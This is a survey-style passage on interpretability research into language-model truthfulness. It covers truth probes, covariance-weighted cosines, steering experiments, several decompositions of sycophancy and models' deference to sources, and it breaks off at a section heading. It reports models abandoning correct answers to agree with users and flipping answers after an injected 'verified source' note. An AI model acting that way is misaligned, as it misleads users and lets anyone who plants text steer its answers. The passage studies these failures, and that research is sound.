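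Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that models represent truth in two dimensions, a general direction that works for every sentence and one that flips with "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two changes with depth. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had examined, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the flipping one. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing. It can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they took activations from layer 52 or later in a 60-layer model. The likelier reason, as Bao and colleagues suggest, is that the model was less capable.

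### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The fullest study of how far a truth direction reaches is Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
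- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, such as whether telling a jury the correct information is wrong.

They added two datasets that separate honesty from the other things a probe might detect. In the one for sycophantic lying, the model first answered science and mathematics questions asked neutrally, then saw each question again with a biography of an expert user who named an answer. The model lied if it dropped its first answer for the user's. Each lie was paired with an honest case, in which the user happened to name the model's first answer. The model gives the answer the user expects in both cases, so they differ only in whether that answer matches its earlier one.

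In the second dataset, the user prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements then count as lies, because the user asked for false ones.

Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the answer tokens. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

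A probe that detected the model's belief should have succeeded on the sycophantic pairs, since belief is what distinguishes them. A probe that detected truth should also have succeeded when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, because the lies are then also false, but the results hardly changed. On the expectation-inverted data, where the labels are reversed, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects would score near 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither. Whatever these probes detect in plain statements, they don't detect it reliably once a user's wishes are involved.

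A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They are right that poor transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction. But "truth" is a loose name for what the joint probe detects, because it has learned to classify a true statement as a lie when the model is playing a dishonest speaker. "Honesty relative to the situation" would be a better description, though the probe may be combining several signals rather than detecting a single property.

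To look for additional directions, they trained a joint probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five orthogonal directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a benchmark about concealed insider trading, and the later ones also worked across domains. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in all the others.

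A separate experiment erased everything that linearly predicted one truth type. New probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some types and failed on others. The model therefore has truth directions that vary in how general they are, which is what "spectrum" in the title means. This means that tests for one universal direction and tests for separate directions can both succeed.

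### How to tell whether two directions agree

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines were near 0 for most pairs of truth probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth, while the probe for sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional truth, yet the cosines for the two pairs were nearly the same. Earlier researchers had often taken a cosine near 0 as a sign that two truth directions were unrelated.

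The reason is that activations in this model have 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on its scores, yet they count fully in the cosine. The remedy is to weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

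Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −24/26, or −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first activation coordinate has a variance of 100 in the data, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. On these data the two probes would rank cases in almost the same order.

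Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is a useful correction, but the 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, another probe whose scores correlate with it will do well too. The measure also requires labeled examples from the new domain to train a probe there, so developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie that nobody has collected yet.

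### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models using probes trained on all the truth types except the ethical one. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The directions had also moved apart. Post-training seems to push the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods.

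They suggest this may be why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between two changes that post-training produces together. The researchers didn't move the representations back together to see whether sycophancy fell. In the Qwen models, the separation appeared only when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly. Transfer to sycophancy was already weak in base models, so the gap did not begin with post-training. These probes don't show whether sycophantic agreement is a single trait.

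### Why a direction can read truth and still worsen answers

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B while it handled 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark with verified answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{question})$$

An increase in the difference means better discrimination, because a general push toward agreeing would raise both terms. Steering toward truth along domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

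The likely explanation is that a good probe direction can be a blend. Suppose that factual truth lies along one axis and sycophantic lying along another at right angles to it. The direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), reads both. Suppose also that a push of one unit along the factual axis raises the correct answer's lead by 0.05, and that the same push along the sycophancy axis lowers it by 0.15. A unit push along the halfway direction then changes the lead by

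$$0.71 \times 0.05 - 0.71 \times 0.15 \approx -0.07$$

The 0.15 is invented, but the direction specific to sycophancy did harm answers more than the general direction did. SimpleQA questions don't include a user's opinion, so the sycophancy component has nothing to correct and can only disturb the answer. A component that doesn't vary in the data needn't affect a probe's reading, but steering always adds the whole vector.

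Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model says. If so, general directions would suit monitoring, but steering would require knowing what kind of question the model is answering. Their test doesn't settle this because it used factual questions, which resemble the data that most of the specific directions were trained on. A test on questions that invite sycophancy might have favored a different direction.

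Steering strengthened knowledge that the model was already using and rarely turned an error into a correct answer. It had almost no effect on the tenth of questions where the model leaned most toward the wrong answer. On the tenth where the model was already surest of the right answer, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. The specific directions made the wrong answer less probable but left the probability of the right one unchanged.

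### Where truth directions run out

A model can mostly judge claims of all five of Ying's truth types by recall. Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to judge a claim, using four Llama and Gemma models with about 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truth became readable early for single facts about cities and much later for arithmetic. A probe trained on single facts also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but it largely failed on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

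Training a probe on a harder task didn't help much. A model can check a claim about a list of two cities without counting, and a probe trained on such claims scored 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the model did represent some information about their truth, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation lost much of their accuracy on two operations, and probes trained on two scored below 0.65 on three.

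Some of these failures may reflect the difference between truth and belief. If a model hasn't computed whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, a probe can't find the answer in its activations. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't tell how often this happened. Longer lists also make sentences longer, which could affect the activations independently of difficulty.

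Placing "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Differently worded instructions to judge the statement produced very similar directions, and with such instructions, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. Asking a model to judge a claim apparently puts it in a state that merely reading the claim does not. This complicates the comparison with sycophantic lying, where the model answers a multiple-choice question and doesn't state a fact in full, so some of the failure to transfer there may come from the format.

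### Whether activations contain more than the output shows

Steering could make models much more truthful if they often represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one. A talk on the 2023 paper *Cognitive Dissonance* illustrates the usual evidence for this with round numbers, in which a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations gets 75%. The 5-point gap could mean that the model sometimes represents the truth but outputs something else. It could also arise because the probe learned something from its labels that the model never had, or because the researchers read the model's output badly.

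*Revealing economic facts* (2025) presents evidence that language models contain knowledge missing from their written answers. A linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The labels could explain part of the advantage, but a linear model trained only on labels for other statistics also beat the written answers.

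Such comparisons also depend on how researchers read the output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty questions to calculate the average activation for right answers and subtracted the average for wrong ones. For each new question, they chose the answer that scored highest along the resulting direction. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge from 48% to 80%. They concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs use.

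The 48% baseline came from showing the model the question without the other options and measuring the probability it assigned to the text of each answer. That probability depends on wording as well as correctness, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The direction did not help when the model wrote its own answers. The model produced five candidate answers for each question in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and the direction was used to select one. The selected answer was right 35.3% of the time, against 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Selecting a correct candidate whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of the model's own answers, which were longer and more varied than the short ones used to compute the direction.

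The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Directions computed from its examples raised accuracy by 38 to 52 points over the same kind of baseline. The science direction added only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models. Directions fitted to one benchmark may reflect how its right and wrong answers are phrased.

A model's outputs can also understate what it has judged when the instructions reverse the meaning of the answer words. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested models that were told to say "No" when an answer was correct. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts scored 0.479, about the level of guessing, while Qwen2.5-14B's scored 0.802. A probe that beats Llama's verdicts in such a test may only show that Llama handles the reversed instruction badly.

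Activations usually add only a little to stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted a model's errors from information in its output, then added activations. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but by at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, where the baseline was already near its ceiling. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with features of the prompt, such as the category of question, and found a gain in predicting correctness of at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

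That second paper also explains why correctness might be hard to find in a model's activations. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes up an answer, so its activations must encode that choice. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model can answer without representing whether it is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. Activations for one type of false answer largely overlapped with those for factual answers, and standard detectors failed. Another type formed separate clusters and was easy to detect. When a model recalls a falsehood in the same way as a fact, steering may have no truth signal to strengthen.

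## Agreement with the user: one trait or several

Sycophancy usually means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers apply the term to a model that accepts a user's wrong sum, takes the user's side on a political question, drops a right answer when challenged, or calls an ordinary question brilliant. Using one word for all these behaviors makes it natural to look for a single activation direction behind them, as researchers did in early steering experiments.

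In 2023, a researcher computed a sycophancy vector in Llama-2-7B from about 5,000 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same opinion question, but only one had an answer that matched the user's described views. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, subtracting the vector made the model's answers more accurate, and adding it made them less accurate. The researcher concluded that pleasing users on matters of opinion and repeating popular falsehoods have, to some extent, a common cause.

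The experiment did not compare the vector with a random one. Many TruthfulQA questions have two prominent answers, the popular one and the true one, so adding almost any vector might switch the model from one to the other. Even a real effect need not come from a single trait. If the agreeable answers were also warmer and less accurate, the vector would combine agreement, warmth and inaccuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly explain why coarse sycophancy vectors work even if sycophancy has several parts.

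### Agreeing with users who are right and users who are wrong

To separate those parts, Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. For the sum 18 − 12, the possibilities are:

| | Model answers 6 | Model answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **User claims 6** | genuine agreement | incorrect disagreement |
| **User claims 5** | correct disagreement | sycophantic agreement |

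They built such cases from arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, and added exaggerated praise of the user to some replies. They kept only questions that the model could answer when asked neutrally, which meant that the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and appeared in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior from activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier correctly identified 58% of sycophantic agreements and misclassified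 nearly all the rest as genuine. In late layers it correctly identified 93%.

These models therefore don't just have an overactive "yes". But the pattern doesn't require a special representation of sycophancy either. Suppose that agreeing adds a vector **a** to the average activation and disagreeing subtracts it, while a true reply adds a vector **t** and a false one subtracts it. Genuine agreement then sits at **a** + **t** and sycophantic agreement at **a** − **t**. If all four kinds of reply are equally common, the two difference-in-means directions point along these same sums. When **a** and **t** are at right angles, the cosine between the directions is

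$$\cos = \frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

The cosine is 0.99 if **t** is 7% as long as **a**, and 0.07 if **t** is 93% as long. So the model might represent agreement in its early layers and add the truth of its reply in later ones. However, truth probes trained on other kinds of statement mostly fail on sycophantic lies, which counts against this account. One could test it directly by computing a truth direction from disagreeing replies alone and checking whether that direction separates the two kinds of agreement.

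Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to test whether the model controls the behaviors separately. In Qwen3-30B, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest change in any other behavior averaged 1.0. But this is limited evidence that the model controls sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim and almost never with a false one. A vector for agreement in general would also have raised sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. The reverse test had the same problem, because the researchers steered genuine agreement downward when sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

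Their test on TruthfulQA questions avoided this problem because it had no knowledge filter. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%.

| Steering | Agrees with misinformation | Agrees with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic agreement subtracted | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Genuine agreement added | 50.7% | 9.1% |

The genuine-agreement vector was clearly selective, because it raised agreement with true claims by nearly half and barely changed agreement with misinformation. The sycophancy vector was less clearly so, cutting agreement with misinformation by 9% of its starting value and agreement with true claims by 3%. In longer conversations where a user keeps pressing a false assumption, adding the sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector.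 Both vectors produced similar increases in the number of times the model reversed its position.

The case for treating praise as a separate trait is stronger. On the TruthfulQA questions, the praise vector changed neither kind of agreement by more than 0.2 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed praise by 38.8 points and the next most affected behavior by 7.9. But the measure of praise was artificial. The model completed the phrase "you are", and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering.

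### Facts and opinions

Agreement itself may divide further, since a user can press a model on a fact or on a matter of taste. The steering vectors that Baez and colleagues computed for these two cases nearly coincided in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) and were close to perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). They also trained probes to recognize replies in which the model gave in, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation. The AUROC scores show the same difference between the models:

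| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts | facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| facts | opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| opinions | opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| opinions | facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so a single direction can detect both behaviors even in the model that seems to separate them. Wording may explain part of the poor transfer. A classifier given only the text of Llama's replies scored 0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions, and a model may use different phrases to concede a fact than to endorse an opinion. The cosines also come from only one layer in each model, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that cosines between related directions can change greatly with depth.

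If Llama has two directions, steering along both should work better than steering along a blend. Baez and colleagues compared a single vector computed from both kinds of example with two vectors whose strengths they could set separately. They allowed only settings that left at most 10% of replies unclassifiable. The lowest rate of factual sycophancy fell from 11% with one vector to 9% with two, and the lowest rate of opinion sycophancy fell from 14% to 7%. The drop in opinion sycophancy is worthwhile, though some of it may come from having more combinations of strengths to try. They didn't run the comparison in Gemma, where a second vector should add little.

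Gemma has nearly the same direction for giving in on facts and on opinions, but it gave in at different rates. Excluding unclear replies, it gave in 74% of the time on facts and 26% on opinions, compared with 34% and 44% for Llama. Gemma's nearly common direction may therefore carry the decision to give in, while other parts of the model determine how much pressure that takes for facts and for opinions.

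*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that in five models the direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the factual one, with absolute cosines below 0.14. This seems to contradict the Gemma result, but the two papers' factual directions represent different things. Pandey's, measured before the model answers, separates prompts in which the user's claim is wrong from prompts in which it is right. The one from Baez and colleagues separates replies that give in from replies that hold firm. Noticing an error could well have little in common with taking a side on a contested question, even in a model where giving in works much the same way for facts and opinions.

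Sycophancy can also be divided by manner. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B and instructed it to respond as a warm, an ingratiating or a conflict-avoiding character. From each activation, they subtracted the activation for a neutral character in the same situation. The resulting differences had a dominant direction common to all three characters, plus weaker directions that distinguished them. Probes classified the three characters perfectly from layer 14 onward, while GPT-4o-mini, shown only the replies, identified the condition 57.8% of the time.

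The perfect score may only show that a probe detected which instruction was in the prompt. Probes still reached 96.7% when the situations alone suggested the manner, but those situations were worded differently, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting the difference in wording. The common direction is the more useful finding because it would explain how one vector can shift many kinds of sycophancy, though it doesn't show that they are all the same.

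Sycophancy and rejection of the user may also be separate traits rather than opposite ends of one scale. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rewrite replies in three steps toward more sycophancy and three steps toward rejecting the user. They passed Llama-3.1-8B's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many thousands, and kept the features that grew steadily stronger in either direction. These features varied mainly along two axes, the intensity of sycophancy and the intensity of rejection.

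If that is right, making a model less sycophantic would not necessarily make it more dismissive. However, the method tends to produce two axes. The researchers selected features separately for each half of the scale, and such features are normally zero or positive, so even a single scale from rejection to flattery would appear as two sets of features, one for each end. Some of the selected features also seem to concern style, such as one automatically described as "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages".

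### Attention heads or a single weight matrix

The next question is which parts of the model produce these directions. Attention consists of many parallel heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier tokens. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts involved when a user doubts a correct answer and the model switches to a wrong one. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA questions.

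In Gemma, probes predicted the switch with 99.6% accuracy from the residual stream and 97.3% from the MLPs. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy, yet steering worked best in those heads. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
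| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Llama, the random direction used for comparison accounts for 9 of the 27 points of improvement. On two other benchmarks, Llama's rate fell by only 5 and 7 points. Gemma's fell by 8 points on the first, slightly more than on TruthfulQA, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the second, a set of science questions.

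The heads that best predicted a switch paid most attention to the user's objection and to the model's apology, such as "You are absolutely right". Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by weakening the influence of these passages. The average cosine between their direction and a truthfulness direction from earlier research was −0.22. Steering toward truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model switched. At least in Gemma, knowing the answer and keeping it when the user objects seem to depend on partly different directions.

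Pandey also traces sycophancy to attention heads. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, many of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's false claim also responded most strongly to false statements presented without a user. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements (69% before, 70% after). These heads appear to help the model resist the user, while those that Genadi and colleagues steered appear to transmit the user's doubt.

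Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The direction comes from comparing prompts that contain true claims with prompts that contain false ones, regardless of how the model answered. The error signal could therefore have been weaker in some of the cases where the model agreed with a false claim.

A third claim about location concerns the model's weights. Each MLP contains large matrices of weights, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

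$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part of the matrix detects one input pattern *v* and produces one output pattern *u*, with a strength σ. The parts are ordered by strength, so the first detects the input pattern that the matrix amplifies most. *Belief Without Justification* (Noël, 2026) reports that this first part of a single MLP matrix mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Weakening it reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it added 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where Noël had predicted from the structure of the weights that the method would fail.

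The method finds the layer from the weights alone, so it can't have picked up quirks in a set of sycophantic examples. But a matrix's strongest pattern probably serves many purposes. Noël reports in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that strong compression affects other capabilities, although in Gemma-4-E2B a suitable amount reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Damage to the model could also lower its sycophancy score by itself. For example, a model that was 90% sycophantic would fall to 50% if it lost track of the question and guessed between two options. Guessing can't explain the largest reduction, which was 77 points, because a fall that large has to end at 23% or lower.

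### Different points on one path

The attention-head and single-matrix findings could both be true. Attention heads could carry the user's objection to the position where the model writes its answer, and an MLP in a later layer could turn it into a preference for the user's answer. Intervening at either point would then reduce sycophancy. MLP steering failed in Genadi and colleagues' experiments, but that doesn't rule this out. They added a probe's direction to the MLP's output, and a direction that predicts a behavior well can still be poor at changing it. Noël instead weakened what the matrix amplifies most.

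Evidence from inside individual models is consistent with agreement developing in stages. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. They applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations to see which answer the model would favor if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, preferences with and without the opinion were similar in the early layers and separated around layers 16 to 19, after which the user's answer dominated. The overall difference between the two sets of predictions peaked around layer 23.

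In Gemma-2-9B, Jain and colleagues found the three manners of sycophancy most distinct at layer 18, but deleting their directions there had little effect. Deletion at layers 22 to 26 had about 80 times the effect. Even so, after subtracting the effect of deleting random directions, the disruption was less than 7% of that caused by setting the whole layer to zero. Adding the same directions to a neutral run, however, reproduced 98% of the shift toward ingratiation and 86% of the shift toward warmth. The model can apparently produce the same behavior in other ways, so a direction can be enough to produce sycophancy without being necessary for it.

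Wang and colleagues also found that the right answer never gained a strong lead in Llama when the user had stated a wrong opinion. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model settles on the right answer and switches to the user's at the last moment. But it is compatible with Pandey's error signal, because a model could detect an error in the user's claim without having settled on the right answer.

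To find out whether two locations lie on one path, researchers could block each one separately and then both together. The effects should add up if the locations belong to separate routes, but if everything passes through both, blocking the second adds nothing once the first is fully blocked. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a related design in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing an earlier feature for addressivity (roughly, the quality of speaking to somebody) and measuring how the activity of a later sycophancy feature changes. The researchers searched for the sycophancy feature only in layers after the addressivity feature, so the design assumes this order. None of these experiments combines the attention heads of Genadi and colleagues with Noël's matrix in the same model.

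### Sentences that turn a line of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which gives sycophancy more time to develop. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) looked for the sentences where these models shift toward the user's wrong answer. It tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions, after a conversation in which the user had expressed uncertainty or described a personal stake.

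In one example, the correct answer is that earthquakes and volcanoes occur at the edges of tectonic plates. The user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation instead. The model reasons correctly for four sentences, then in the fifth cites the village as a reason to lean toward the user's answer. The logarithm of the probability ratio between the right and wrong answers drops from 5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favor of the right answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

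To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers cut the reasoning off just before it and had the model finish 20 times, then did the same from just after it. The importance of sentence *k* is the difference in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \mathrm{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}) - \mathrm{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic traces contained at least one sentence that raised or lowered accuracy by that much, compared with 13% of the correct traces. Duszenko and colleagues infer that sycophantic reasoning depends on a few pivotal sentences, usually early in the trace.

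The researchers found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 traces, but the percentages above imply that only about 140 traces contained any. Those traces would have roughly ten anchors each, although traces average only about 20 sentences. Accuracy can drop by 50 points again only after it has recovered, so either it often fell and recovered repeatedly within a trace, or the labels are less reliable than the definition suggests. Some errors may also not be sycophantic, since the researchers kept any question that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts.

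Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted sycophancy with 55% to 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. At the anchor sentence they reached 73% to 78%. The researchers conclude from this that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome, which is fair for the Llama model, where the prompt probe reached only 55%. In the smallest model it reached 68%, so most of the detectable signal was there before the reasoning began. The text itself explains some of the later rise. Probes scored 15 points higher than a classifier that used only the words in Llama, but 9 points lower in Falcon-H1R-7B.

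*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) distinguishes reasoning traces that reduce sycophancy from those that increase it or merely hide it behind plausible arguments. A sycophancy vector computed from short, direct replies may therefore miss much of the sycophancy in a reasoning model, where it can depend on what the model has just written.

### Whether the word names one disposition

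"Sycophancy" covers more than one disposition, so a model that stops flattering its users may still accept their mistakes. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement in all five models they examined, and the steering results support the separation in the three models they steered.

Whether agreement with the user is one trait or several depends on the model. Gemma-3-12B seems to have something close to a single disposition to give in, which both facts and opinions can trigger, though not equally easily. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have at least two overlapping dispositions. The models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference. They also differ in architecture and training, and a comparison of two models can't show which difference matters.

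Pandey found that facts and opinions engaged many of the same attention heads but produced nearly perpendicular directions, so agreement in the same model can look like one trait when researchers count shared heads and several when they compare directions. The most important test for steering is whether changing one behavior changes the other. By that test, a developer could reasonably start with one vector for giving in to users in Gemma-3-12B, but would need to handle facts and opinions separately in Llama-3.1-8B.

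## Deference to sources and authorities

Source deference is adopting an answer because the prompt attributes it to an outside source, such as a document, an expert or a tool. A model needs some of this deference to benefit from looking things up. For example, if it looks up a museum's closing time and the page contradicts its answer, it should change the answer. User-directed sycophancy can look similar in the model's outputs, but using one direction to suppress both could also remove this useful deference.

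### When a source should change an answer

How far a source should move a model depends on the source's reliability and on how sure the model already was. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If the model favors A and the source names B, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of B against A:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{source names } B)}{P(A \mid \text{source names } B)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{p}{(1-p)/3}$$

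When a source that is right 90% of the time answers B, its answer multiplies the odds of B over A by 27. A model should then switch to B if it had considered A ten times as likely, but not if it had considered A a hundred times as likely. If the source is right 25% of the time, it is guessing, so the factor is 1 and the model's odds should stay the same. If the source is never right, its answer rules B out.

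*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used this kind of benchmark to compare a Gemma and a Qwen model. Both models moved toward the advice of a source described in the prompt as right 25% of the time, and even toward one described as right 0% of the time. Both also moved further for a source with 1% accuracy than for one with 5%.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, because the model has no access to the answer key. By this standard, deferring to a source that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable.

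Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. A model should revise its answer more when the source is reliable, and also more when the source's figure is closer to the truth than the model's own estimate. The second requirement is fair only where the model knows enough to recognize an implausible figure. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a certain figure. The models were near chance on both requirements. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much influence. Newer and larger models did better on the second requirement but not on the first.

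Shapira and colleagues found that all four frontier models they tested followed a source more often as its accuracy rose. But their prompts stated the accuracy, while Ashkinaze and colleagues left the models to recall each site's reputation.

### A note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) make the most detailed attempt to find source deference inside models. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether Ophelia is a moon of Uranus or Saturn. They then asked again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn." Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer from Uranus to Saturn.

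Of the questions each model answered correctly without the note, the share that flipped to the wrong answer with it was 45% in Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4, 63% in Gemma-4, 65% in GPT-OSS, 83% in OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.1, and 88% in Grok-4.20, but only 0.6% in Gemini-3.1-Pro. These rates measure how strongly the note affects a model, not how unreasonable the change is, since a source that really was verified might deserve belief. But the note gives no evidence of verification, and anyone who can edit a web page can add such a note.

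Compliance rose as the wording became more authoritative. In Gemma-4, the wrong-answer rate was about 13% after "One source suggests the answer might be" and 67% after the verified-source note. The first wording is also less certain ("might be"), so part of the increase may come from certainty rather than authority.

Most of the models gave less weight to a user who said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by a wrong answer than to the source note with the same answer. The source note raised GPT-OSS's wrong-answer rate by 79 percentage points, and the user's claim raised it by 21. For Grok, the increases were 80 and 1. The two effects were similar for Qwen3.5.

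### The authority, source and user directions

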